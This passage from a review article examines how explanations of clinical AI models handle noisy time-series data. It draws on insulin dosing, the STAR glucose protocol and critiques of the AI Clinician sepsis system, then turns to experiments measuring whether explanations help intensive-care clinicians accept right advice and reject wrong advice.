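Developers can also compare the patient with a narrower group. With a weight of 0.1 and invented averages, her creatinine of 90 gets a different share each time:

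| Compared with | Reference creatinine | Creatinine's share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the training data | 90 | 0 |
| Women of her age | 70 | +2 |
| Other patients in intensive care | 120 | −3 |
| Her own usual level | 60 | +3 |

All four shares are faithful to the model, so a chart is hard to interpret unless it names the comparison group. The last row is the useful one for a doctor looking for new kidney damage. However, changing the reference changes only the explanation. The model still gives the patient the same score as an otherwise identical patient whose creatinine has always been 90. The score can reflect the rise only if the developer includes her baseline, or the ratio of her current value to her baseline, as an input.

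### How much one dose of insulin shows

A treatment recommendation requires more personal information than a risk score does, because the right dose depends on how strongly the patient responds. Suppose a patient's glucose falls from 10 to 8 mmol/L after 2 units of insulin, and nothing else affects it. Her estimated response is a fall of 1.0 mmol/L per unit. If each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L, the standard deviation of the measured fall is $0.5\sqrt2=0.71$ mmol/L, or 0.35 mmol/L per unit of insulin. The 95% interval for her response is then about 0.3 to 1.7 mmol/L per unit.

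To get a further fall of 3 mmol/L, the doctor divides 3 by the response. The estimate gives a dose of 3 units, but across the interval the dose ranges from about 1.8 to 10 units. If the doctor gives 3 units, the patient's glucose could end up anywhere from 2.9 mmol/L, which is dangerously low, to 7.1. The explanation "three units, because her glucose falls by 1 mmol/L per unit" is faithful to the calculation, but it leaves out this range of outcomes, which the doctor needs to judge the risk.

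Data from other patients can narrow the range. Suppose earlier patients responded by 1.5 mmol/L per unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Combining that with her own result gives an estimate of 1.2 and an interval of 0.6 to 1.7, so the dose lies between 1.7 and 5 units. This range is much safer, but a third of the weight in the estimate of her response now comes from other patients.

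Four such tests on the patient herself would narrow the range to between 2.2 and 4.6 units, provided her response stayed the same throughout, but in critical illness it often changes. Even identical treatments can have different effects in one person. *Rethinking World Models for Biosignals* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a study of 36 people with epilepsy who received more than 10,000 electrical pulses to the brain. The state of the brain just before a pulse helped predict the response.

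### Causes that the readings cannot separate

Even with perfect readings, the response to insulin may remain unknown, because glucose also changes for other reasons. A nurse may have slowed the feed, or a surge of stress hormones may have passed. If $s$ is the fall per unit of insulin, $u$ the dose and $d$ the change that would have happened anyway, then

$$\Delta G=d-s\,u$$

and a fall of 2 mmol/L after 2 units gives one equation with two unknowns. Each row of this table fits the readings exactly:

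| Fall per unit of insulin | Change without insulin | Glucose after the first 2 units | Forecast after 4 more units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.5 | +1 | 8 | 3 |

A quantity is not identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. Insulin accounts for half of the first fall in the top row and more than all of it in the bottom row. The forecasts after 4 more units range from a normal glucose to a dangerously low one. Giving a different dose would help distinguish the rows, but repeating the same dose under the same conditions would not, however often the nurse measured. If 4 units lowered glucose by 3 mmol/L, only the top row would fit, as long as $s$ and $d$ had stayed constant.

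Delayed effects cause a similar problem. Insulin injected under the skin acts for hours, so perhaps only half of its effect had appeared when the nurse measured 8. The full response would then be 2.0 mmol/L per unit. If the doctor relied on the estimate of 1.0 and gave another 3 units, that dose would lower glucose by 6, and the first dose would lower it by another 2. Her calculated glucose would fall from 8 to zero.

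Patients also differ in how long the delay lasts. Bao and colleagues cite a 1979 study of a paralysing drug whose effect lagged behind its concentration in the blood, at a rate that varied from person to person. Such models typically have the form

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=k\,(C-E)$$

where $C$ is the concentration in the blood, $E$ the concentration where the drug acts, and $k$ the patient's own rate. If the blood level is constant and the lag has a half-time of 5 minutes, 75% of the effect has appeared after 10 minutes. With a half-time of 20 minutes, only 29% has. When a patient has received several doses, an explanation that credits the latest one may therefore credit the wrong dose, a risk that Bao and colleagues also point out.

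Records from thousands of patients reduce the noise, but doctors don't hand out treatments at random. Imagine a drug that lowers the risk of death by a fifth, and doctors who give it mostly to the severely ill:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 8 of 200 (4%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All patients | 328 of 1,000 (33%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

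A model without severity among its inputs would associate the drug with more than twice the risk of death. An attribution would then correctly show that the drug raises a patient's score in the model, even though the drug actually lowers the risk. One remedy is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment she received. A severely ill patient on the drug counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and a mildly ill patient on the drug counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted death rates are 22% with the drug and 27.5% without it, which correctly reflects the drug's benefit.

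Treatment that continues over time makes this harder. A drug given at 10:00 raises the blood pressure at 12:00, and that pressure then affects the dose at 12:00. An analyst has to adjust for this pressure to estimate the effect of the second dose, but doing so removes part of the effect of the first. Weighting at each step can solve the problem under certain conditions. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists two that often fail in practice. First, the records must contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, and they don't if the doctor acted on how frail the patient looked. Second, every treatment being compared must have had some chance of being given to patients with the same history. If a protocol sends everyone above a certain creatinine level to dialysis, the hospital's records don't show what would happen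 to such patients without it.

### Dosing for a range of responses

STAR (Stochastic TARgeted), a protocol for controlling glucose in intensive care developed largely in New Zealand, deals with much of this by estimating one quantity per patient and then dosing for a range. In simplified form, its model of the body is

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-p\,G-S_I\,G\,Q+\frac{P+E-C}{V}$$

where $G$ is blood glucose, $Q$ the insulin active in the tissues, $P$ the glucose from feeding, $E$ the glucose that the liver makes, $C$ the glucose that the brain uses, and $V$ the volume in which glucose spreads. The constant $p$ covers removal that doesn't depend on insulin. The software calculates $Q$ from the recorded doses, which accounts for the delay in their effect, and holds $p$, $E$ and $C$ at population values. After each measurement, it finds the insulin sensitivity $S_I$ that makes the calculated glucose match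 the readings.

Another model, built from changes in insulin sensitivity in earlier patients, forecasts a range for $S_I$ over the next one to three hours. The software converts this into a range of glucose values for each possible combination of insulin and feeding. It then chooses a treatment aimed at the target band that keeps the risk of glucose falling below a lower limit, typically 4.4 mmol/L, to about 5%.

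In the insulin example, suppose each unit is forecast to lower the patient's glucose by 0.5 to 1.5 mmol/L, and her glucose is now 8 mmol/L. A dose of 2.4 units would leave it between 4.4 and 6.8. A dose of 3 units, based on the single best estimate, could lower it to 3.5. An explanation that gave the forecast range along with the 2.4-unit dose would show the doctor why the dose is smaller than the best estimate suggests.

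STAR assumes values for the other quantities in its model so that it can estimate insulin sensitivity. If this patient's liver makes more glucose than the assumed population value, her fitted sensitivity will be too low. Errors in the glucose readings, including the lag of a sensor under the skin, also affect the fitted sensitivity. "Her insulin sensitivity has fallen" can therefore be the true reason for a change in the recommended dose, even when the fitted value fell because of the liver, the feeding pump or the sensor. The dose may still be safe, because the sensitivities fitted to earlier patients contained similar errors, which widened the forecast range.

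### Personal models with a similar fit

Peng and Bui (2026), in *Similar Predictive Fit but Different Latent Dynamics*, fitted a separate model to the brain recordings of each of 198 people, half of whom had epilepsy. They divided each recording into 30-second segments, sorted the segments into four states, and predicted each person's next state from the earlier ones. The predictions were about equally good in both groups, with an average area under the curve of 0.855 for people with epilepsy and 0.861 for the others. But the models for people with epilepsy used an average of 10.0 of the 16 possible links between states, compared with 5.7 in the other group.

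Part of this gap arises because the models for 29 people without epilepsy and 8 with it had no links at all. Without these models, the averages would be about 10.9 and 8.0. The study shows that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether two personal models work the same way. However, it compares different people, so it doesn't show that two equally accurate models of one patient would disagree. Peng and Bui also had no repeat recordings, so they couldn't check whether a person's links stay the same from week to week.

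*Learning Response-Aware Patient Dynamics for Respiratory Support* (Lu and Nemati, 2026) addresses a problem much like the one in the insulin table. Its model forecasts the next six hours for patients who receive oxygen or help with breathing, and splits each predicted change into a baseline part and a part associated with the support. Moving some of the change from one part to the other would leave the forecast the same, so Lu and Nemati train the model to keep the support part close to zero when a patient breathes room air.

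The model was trained on the records of 6,762 intensive-care patients and tested on later patients and on 791 patients from another institution. In the external test, its typical error was 0.880 standard deviations, compared with 0.878 for the best competing model and 0.901 for carrying the last reading forward. Adding the support part alone increased the mean squared error in that test from 0.778 to 0.814. The full model, which also feeds the predicted change back into its representation of the patient, had an error of 0.775. Accuracy therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the split is right.

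For very sick patients, the split is also an extrapolation, because hardly anyone in their condition breathes room air. Lu and Nemati state that the support part is not a causal effect, partly because the model doesn't separate it from other treatments given at the same time. Labelling the support part "effect of oxygen" on a chart would therefore go beyond what they claim.

*PerCaM-Health* (Khatibi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) draws a causal graph for each patient, with arrows such as "sleep affects stress" and "stress affects glucose". The method first learns one graph from all patients, then adjusts the strength of its arrows to each patient's data. Khatibi and colleagues report that 92% of the arrows it found were correct and that it found 97% of the true ones. But they tested it only on simulated data, with 120 patients, 60 time steps and six variables. The simulated patients all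 have the same seven arrows, which differ only in strength. This suits a method that never adds an arrow for one patient alone, but a real patient with an unusual reaction to a drug may need such an arrow. Khatibi and colleagues say that if important confounders are missing, users should interpret the arrows as predictive relationships, not causes.

Simulations are still useful because researchers know each simulated patient's true response. The sepsis simulator in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), built from intensive-care records, gives each simulated patient its own disease course and treatment response. Comparison with randomised trials would be stronger evidence. HealthFormer, one of the models that Bao and colleagues review, has been tested this way. Its developers compared its predictions with a nutrition trial held out of training and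 with published trials of other treatments. Such tests are still rare. In *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues screened 1,455 records on models that simulate how patients change and found 14 studies that met their strict definition. They describe most current work as retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to recommend treatment from intensive-care records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but disagree about how much of each to give.

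The system uses reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the sequence of actions with the best long-term result. Its developers took 17,083 admissions from a Boston hospital and summarised each patient every four hours with 48 variables. They sorted these summaries into 750 groups, or states, of similar patients. They also divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. By counting what happened to patients after each action, they estimated the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. The value of an action is then

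$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

where the reward $R$ is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if she dies, and $\gamma=0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The system recommends the action with the highest value.

Sorting patients into states creates sharp boundaries. The software assigns each patient to the state with the nearest centre, and the recommendation depends only on that state. If mean arterial pressure were the only variable, one state might be centred on 60 mmHg, where the system recommends a vasopressor, and another on 70, where it doesn't, so the boundary would be at 65. If a patient's true pressure is 66 and the reading has an error of 4 mmHg, she ends up in the lower state 40% of the time. Her state, her dose and the stated reason ("low blood pressure") then change together. Because the reason always matches the dose,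 a doctor who sees only one of the two results has no sign that anything is wrong.

With 48 variables, an error in one reading usually moves a patient only a small part of the way to the next centre, but there are also many more boundaries. Applying the system to repeated measurements would show how often a patient changes state. The developers also built 500 versions from different clusterings of the data and kept the one with the best lower estimate of its value. Comparing the doses these versions recommend for the same patient would test consistency across retraining with little extra computation. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had earlier proposed continuous patient states. This avoids sudden changes of state, but if a system still has to choose from a fixed list of doses, its recommendation can jump wherever two doses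 have equal value.

Another criticism is that some recommendations are based on very few patients. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (*Trajectory Inspection*, 2020) rebuilt the system from its public code and examined cases where it recommended unusually aggressive treatment. One state occurred 632 times in the training data, and its typical readings were mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. The most common treatment, chosen 161 times, was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The rebuilt system recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose, a combination doctors had chosen 6 times.

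Six cases are too few to justify such a treatment. Even if all six patients had done well, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. A search for the best of 25 actions also tends to favour rare ones. If every action had a true survival rate of 80%, all six patients given a rare action would still survive about a quarter of the time, and that action would then probably look better than actions given to hundreds of patients.

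One patient in that state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had almost stopped her fluids and vasopressors, but the rebuilt system recommended restarting both in larger doses. Ji and colleagues think this would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs. In some of the system's simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, which no sensible doctor would allow. A chart showing her white blood cell count as the reason for treatment might have been faithful to the model. But white cells commonly rise after surgery, and the kinds of input Ji and colleagues list do not include a recent operation.

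Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded to another group of critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They stressed that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready for clinical use. They also noted that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the treatments given matched the recommendation. That is reassuring for those states, but in the other 237, almost a third, doctors had rarely chosen the recommended treatment.

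The critics had also noticed that a policy of giving no drugs often scored better than the doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the scoring method gives weight only to patients whose actual treatment matched the policy, and that patients who received no drugs were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score did not have this problem, because the system recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that the system isn't simply recommending no treatment, but the patients who received its recommended doses may still have been less sick than the others. The same doubt applies to the original paper's finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, because patients who needed unusual doses may have been sicker to begin with.

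The original paper described the recommendations as individualised and clinically interpretable. Its evidence was a separate random forest model that predicted whether the system would recommend a drug and ranked the variables by importance. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that this ranking does not explain the recommendation for an individual patient, and conceded that four-hour steps are quite coarse. A vasopressor works within minutes, so a doctor may have changed the dose several times within one step. The system later became the basis for a study of clinicians' reactions, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023).

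### When two doses are nearly equal

A doctor who receives a recommendation usually wants to know why this dose is better than another. An attribution for the value of the recommended dose doesn't answer that. Suppose a system estimates the following chances of survival for one patient, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points:

| Vasopressor dose | Estimated survival |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
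| Low | 85.8% |
| Medium | 86.0% |

The system recommends the medium dose. An attribution might list the patient's age, her lactate and her low blood pressure, but the list for the low dose would be almost the same, since both doses have almost the same value. To explain the choice, the software would have to subtract one attribution from the other and show what makes up the difference:

$$\phi_i(\text{medium})-\phi_i(\text{low})$$

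Here these differences add up to the 0.2-point gap, apart from any difference between the two doses for the reference patient. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the probability that the medium dose is better is about 53%. Any explanation of why lactate favours the medium dose would be an explanation of noise. The explanation that the available evidence supports is that the two doses are about equally good and both look better than no dose.

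It therefore also makes more sense to judge stability by the expected harm from changed recommendations than by the number of changes. If a small error in the blood pressure reading switches the recommendation from a medium dose of vasopressor to a low one, a test that counts changes records a failure, although the patient loses almost nothing. A switch to no vasopressor would lower the chance of survival by about 8 percentage points. In the low-medium case, most of the harm would come from the explanation, if it gave the doctor a firm reason to insist on one of the doses.

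Two doses can have nearly equal estimates and still differ for this patient. Among the similar patients behind the estimate, the medium dose might raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points for half and lower it by 10 for the other half. The average difference would be zero even though the choice of dose mattered for every patient. A doctor who knows that the patient has a heart rhythm problem, which vasopressors can make worse, may have a good reason to choose the lower dose even if the model's estimates don't favor it.

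### Changing the reading or helping the patient

An attribution for a risk score is even further from a reason for treatment. In the toy model, each additional mmHg of mean arterial pressure lowers the score by half a point. A doctor could raise the recorded pressure by 7 mmHg with fluids, with a vasopressor, or by lowering the pressure sensor by about 10 cm. In all three cases, the pressure input lowers the score by 3.5 points and gets the same attribution, because the model receives only the recorded number. But the fluids might help a patient who has lost blood and harm one whose heart is failing, and moving a correctly placed sensor helps no patient.

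Even a real improvement in a reading may not help the patient. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues note that randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets in sepsis. They also cite trials in which treatments meant to improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels worsened long-term survival. Low blood pressure can predict death well because it shows how sick the patient is, while the treatments that raise it can themselves do harm. To justify a treatment, an explanation has to compare what would happen to the patient with and without it. That comparison needs evidence from trials, or from records of similar patients, some of whom received the treatment and some of whom did not.

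## How do clinicians use explanations, and do they notice bad ones?

Clinicians usually start by comparing an explanation with their own view of the patient. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians, five judged the system's advice by whether it matched what they would have done. An explanation can also help clinicians decide whether to look again at the patient. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised, which helps show whether more fluid would help. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most cardiovascular clinicians who wanted several kinds of explanation liked attributions for a quick overview and counterfactuals for predictions that seemed uncertain. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac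 surgery, notes that attributions help teams discuss individual cases at meetings and can reveal implausible behaviour by the model.

A doctor may accept a wrong output because the explanation sounds plausible, or reject a right one because the explanation looks odd. She may also treat or retest the highlighted reading as if it were the cause of the illness. Experiments have measured how often clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice, but they seldom show how much the explanation contributed. The danger of mistaking a highlighted reading for the cause has been argued for but hardly tested.

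### Sepsis recommendations with and without a reason

The 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* used a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, a system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. They thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real hospital records. They had no AI for the first patient, a recommended dose for the second, and a recommended dose with a SHAP chart for the third. For the fourth, they saw a recommended dose with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by estimated value and coloured by how often doctors had chosen each one. The researchers chose cases in which the recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done.

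On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the dose alone (95% interval 0.24 to 1.43). They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher (0.51 to 1.66). Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system may explain part of these gains.

The clinicians' decisions hardly changed. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation. Each figure comes from only 24 decisions, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points between two displays.

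Full agreement is also a crude measure of influence. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, two accepted at least part of every recommendation, and three either followed a recommendation completely or overruled it. The other twelve decided on parts of a recommendation separately. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, or give fluid first and wait a couple of hours before deciding on the vasopressor.

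The AI Clinician recommends one treatment for each group of similar patients. The researchers trained a separate model to recognise each group, and used SHAP to show which readings had placed a patient in a particular group. Some clinicians mistook this for an explanation of why the group should get fluids rather than a vasopressor. One sensibly questioned why a low blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that the kidneys clear) would favour fluids, which the chart did not show, and went against the advice.

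Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied a larger group of 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients from a pool of 24. For some patients the doctors had no advice. For others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with its most important readings. The researchers then measured how far the prescriptions differed from those that doctors made without advice:

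| Advice shown | Difference in fluid (ml/h) | Difference in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. If the published standard deviations (83 and 60 ml/h) describe the spread across the 24 patients, the 95% interval for the explanation's effect on fluid runs from about −46 to +36 ml/h, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The differences in prescriptions were also measured without regard to direction, so a doctor who moved away from the AI's dose counts as much as one who moved towards it.

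Doctors spent about 83 seconds on a case with an explanation and 79 on a case with only the AI's dose, which left little time to study the reasons. They rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. In the study of 24 clinicians, explanations improved the ratings without changing the decisions. To learn whether explanations affect prescribing, a hospital therefore has to look at the prescriptions rather than ask doctors whether they find the explanations useful.

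### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for six patients, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was a much larger vasopressor dose for a patient with raised blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

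The screen always showed four explanations: how the dose compared with its alternatives, how it would change the short-term risk of death, which five readings mattered most, and which three training examples were most influential.

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). In about half of the remaining unsafe cases, they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have caught the error. This is fairly reassuring, but the unsafe doses were extreme. A dose that was 30% too high because of a bad pressure reading would be much harder to recognise. All the doctors saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

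Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of these doctors looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that the doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference of 19 with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 42. The doctors may therefore have given no extra attention to the explanations of unsafe advice, or over 50% more. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to tell which.

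The doctors also rated the training examples least useful, even though they looked at them the most after adjusting for each explanation's size on the screen. The training examples drew 6.1 times the attention expected by chance, compared with 3.3 times for the list of important readings, but were rated 1.4 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4.

Festor and colleagues found in a simulation that doctors looked at the monitor and the chart no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They were more likely to want a colleague's second opinion, which they wanted in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Checking the data again would have helped little in the simulation because the doctors had just read it. On a real ward, a second look could reveal that a pressure sensor had slipped down the side of the bed.

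### Displays that show change over time

Most of these explanations were lists, which don't show when a reading mattered. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026) compared three displays that include time. The researchers trained a random forest on hourly readings from 4,608 patients to predict whether a patient would soon need a breathing tube. In an online survey, 206 clinicians viewed the model's SHAP values as a bar chart, a force plot that shows them as arrows pushing the risk up or down, and a heatmap that combines them with the readings in one grid.

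About 55% of the clinicians preferred the heatmap, 30% the force plot and 15% the bar chart. But they answered only 76% of the comprehension questions about the heatmap correctly, compared with 92% for the force plot and 90% for the bar chart. The heatmap may have scored lower partly because it contains more information and allows harder questions. The survey didn't test whether any of the formats leads to better decisions.

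When a heatmap shows readings and contributions in one grid, a clinician can see whether the patient changed or only the model's weighting did, which was easy to miss in the sepsis chart by Lauritsen and colleagues. But a heatmap can also mislead when measurements are missing. The software in the breathing-tube study filled gaps with the last available value or the population average. Unless the display marks filled cells, a clinician could mistake six identical cells in a row for six measurements that agree.

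The interface in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* plotted readings as lines, coloured abnormal values red, and added arrows for changes over the previous four hours. Clinicians who commented on the design found it easier to use than existing hospital records. But an arrow can make noise look like a trend. Unless the software hides such small changes, a creatinine rise from 88 to 92 µmol/L would get an upward arrow that suggests failing kidneys, even though the rise is well within expected variation.

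### Wrong advice with a plausible reason

Researchers need cases with a known right answer to measure whether explanations lead clinicians to accept wrong advice. Sepsis has few such cases, so the clearest experiments come from other areas of medicine.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored each drug as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst) for each patient. The recommendations were simulated, and a third of them were deliberately wrong. Some came without an explanation and some with a placebo, a sentence saying only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Others listed four features of the patient's history or gave prescribing rules of thumb. Without any recommendation, clinicians scored an average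 of 0.357 (0.333 to 0.381). With recommendations, they scored as follows:

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 (0.355 to 0.433) | 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) |
| Placebo | 0.357 (0.318 to 0.397) | 0.311 (0.262 to 0.359) |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 (0.356 to 0.437) | 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 (0.352 to 0.428) | 0.327 (0.277 to 0.376) |

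Wrong recommendations lowered the scores, and the lowest score came from wrong advice with a list of patient features. That score was significantly lower than the score without a recommendation, but this difference combines the effects of the advice and its explanation. Adding the feature list to the same wrong advice changed the score by −0.036, with an interval of about −0.10 to +0.03. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice does harm, but only suggests that a plausible explanation makes the harm worse.

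Clinicians also seemed barely aware when the advice was wrong. Their average confidence was 3.62 out of 5 with wrong advice and 3.65 with right advice, and they rated the wrong advice almost as helpful (3.40 against 3.52). Experience may not correct this quickly, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians have difficulty learning from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

A randomised experiment in 13 US states tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. It involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In two cases without AI, their accuracy was 73.0% (68.3% to 77.8%). In six further cases, 231 clinicians saw only the AI's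 predictions and 226 also saw explanations. Half of the predictions came from a standard model and half from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (−2.7 to 7.2), which was not significant. Even an improvement of 7.2 points, the top of that range, would have left them less accurate than they were without AI.

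These explanations were image-based, so the result applies to noisy time series only by analogy. Explanations of time series may be harder to check. A clinician can look at the highlighted part of an X-ray and judge whether it shows disease, but a highlighted lactate of 2.3 looks the same whether the sample was analysed promptly or left for two hours.

### Right advice with an odd reason

Clinicians also reject correct advice, and they may do so more often than they accept wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time (487 of 569). These figures don't measure how explanations affect dermatologists'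 judgement.

The results from the simulated ward suggest the same. If 5 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped them at the rates that Festor and colleagues measured, they would stop about 4 unsafe recommendations and 28 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose is not necessarily a mistake, since nobody knows the best dose in sepsis and a doctor may reasonably prefer another. But a model that outperformed doctors would lose much of its benefit if they stopped over a quarter of its safe advice.

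There is less evidence that odd explanations cause these rejections. The clinician who questioned the low blood urea nitrogen is one documented case, though nobody knows whether the rejected advice was correct. Several doctors in the 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. These remarks show that clinicians judge advice by its explanation, but not how often this leads them to reject correct advice.

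Doctors are sometimes right to reject a prediction because its explanation is odd, since an odd explanation can reveal that the model has learned something irrelevant. But a model that is working as well as its data allow can also produce odd explanations. In the earlier breathing example, noisy breathing counts led the regression to put almost as much weight on the pulse as on breathing, even though the pulse had no effect of its own. A doctor who rejected every prediction based on the pulse would be right about the physiology, but would reject the best predictions available from those readings.

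### Acting on the highlighted reading

If lactate is at the top of the chart, a doctor may order another lactate test. This is a sensible way to check the number, but a lower result doesn't mean the patient is safe. In the toy example, the alarm still sounded after the lower second result because blood pressure and creatinine also raised the score. Treating the lactate is riskier. Lactate also rises after a seizure, and giving fluids until it falls would not treat the seizure and could overload a weak heart.

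An attribution does not describe causes in the patient, which is a strong theoretical reason not to treat a reading just because an explanation highlights it. But none of the intensive-care experiments above counted how often highlighting led clinicians to retest or treat a reading. They mostly recorded fluid and vasopressor doses, which a doctor can change for many reasons.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the effect. They showed 39 nurses and physicians the readings of five patients whom a neural network had identified as likely to deteriorate. The participants listed the five variables they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw an attribution from integrated gradients, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order, and could revise their list after each one. All three changed the lists,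 and attributions had the most significant effects.

This suggests that an explanation can change which readings a clinician considers important, and so could affect what she tests or treats. But some people revise a list just because they are asked to reconsider it, and there was no control group that reconsidered its list without seeing an explanation. The comparison also favoured attributions, which showed 5.6 variables on average, compared with 3.8 for the other two kinds, and so had more chances to change a list of five.

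The patients in this study are relevant to measurement noise because the researchers created them by altering real high-risk cases. They changed a tenth of the time points in a tenth of the variables, always in the direction that raised the predicted risk. Some of the highlighted readings may therefore have been false. The researchers knew which readings they had altered, but they asked participants about trust, understanding and importance, not whether they doubted any reading. An expert had confirmed that the cases looked realistic, so the participants probably had little chance of recognising the false values.

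The attribution charts also omitted the absolute size of each contribution, which could have prompted doubt. They showed how far each contribution stood out from the others in standard deviations, so the chart would have looked the same if every contribution had been ten times smaller. A clinician could see which reading ranked first, but not whether it had raised the risk by 20 percentage points or by 2.

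### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments show that explanations help clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians who work with AI, describes one in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice than those who saw none. In 11 of the review's 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of those 11, clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

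The benefits of explanations seem to depend on the reader and the task. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review which found that clear, relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can reduce it. It also cites a study in which explanations helped with ambiguous cases and supported less experienced staff. But more trust is a benefit only when the model's advice is reliable. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, a review of systems that combine several types of data, such as images and vital signs, found no study of whether explanations improve decisions without adding mental effort or making clinicians too ready to follow the computer.

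Explanations may be more useful when clinicians can check them, as *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports for chest X-rays. For a time series, an equivalent explanation would open the original trace, with the time of each blood sample, so that the doctor can see whether the highlighted value is a real measurement and how old it is.

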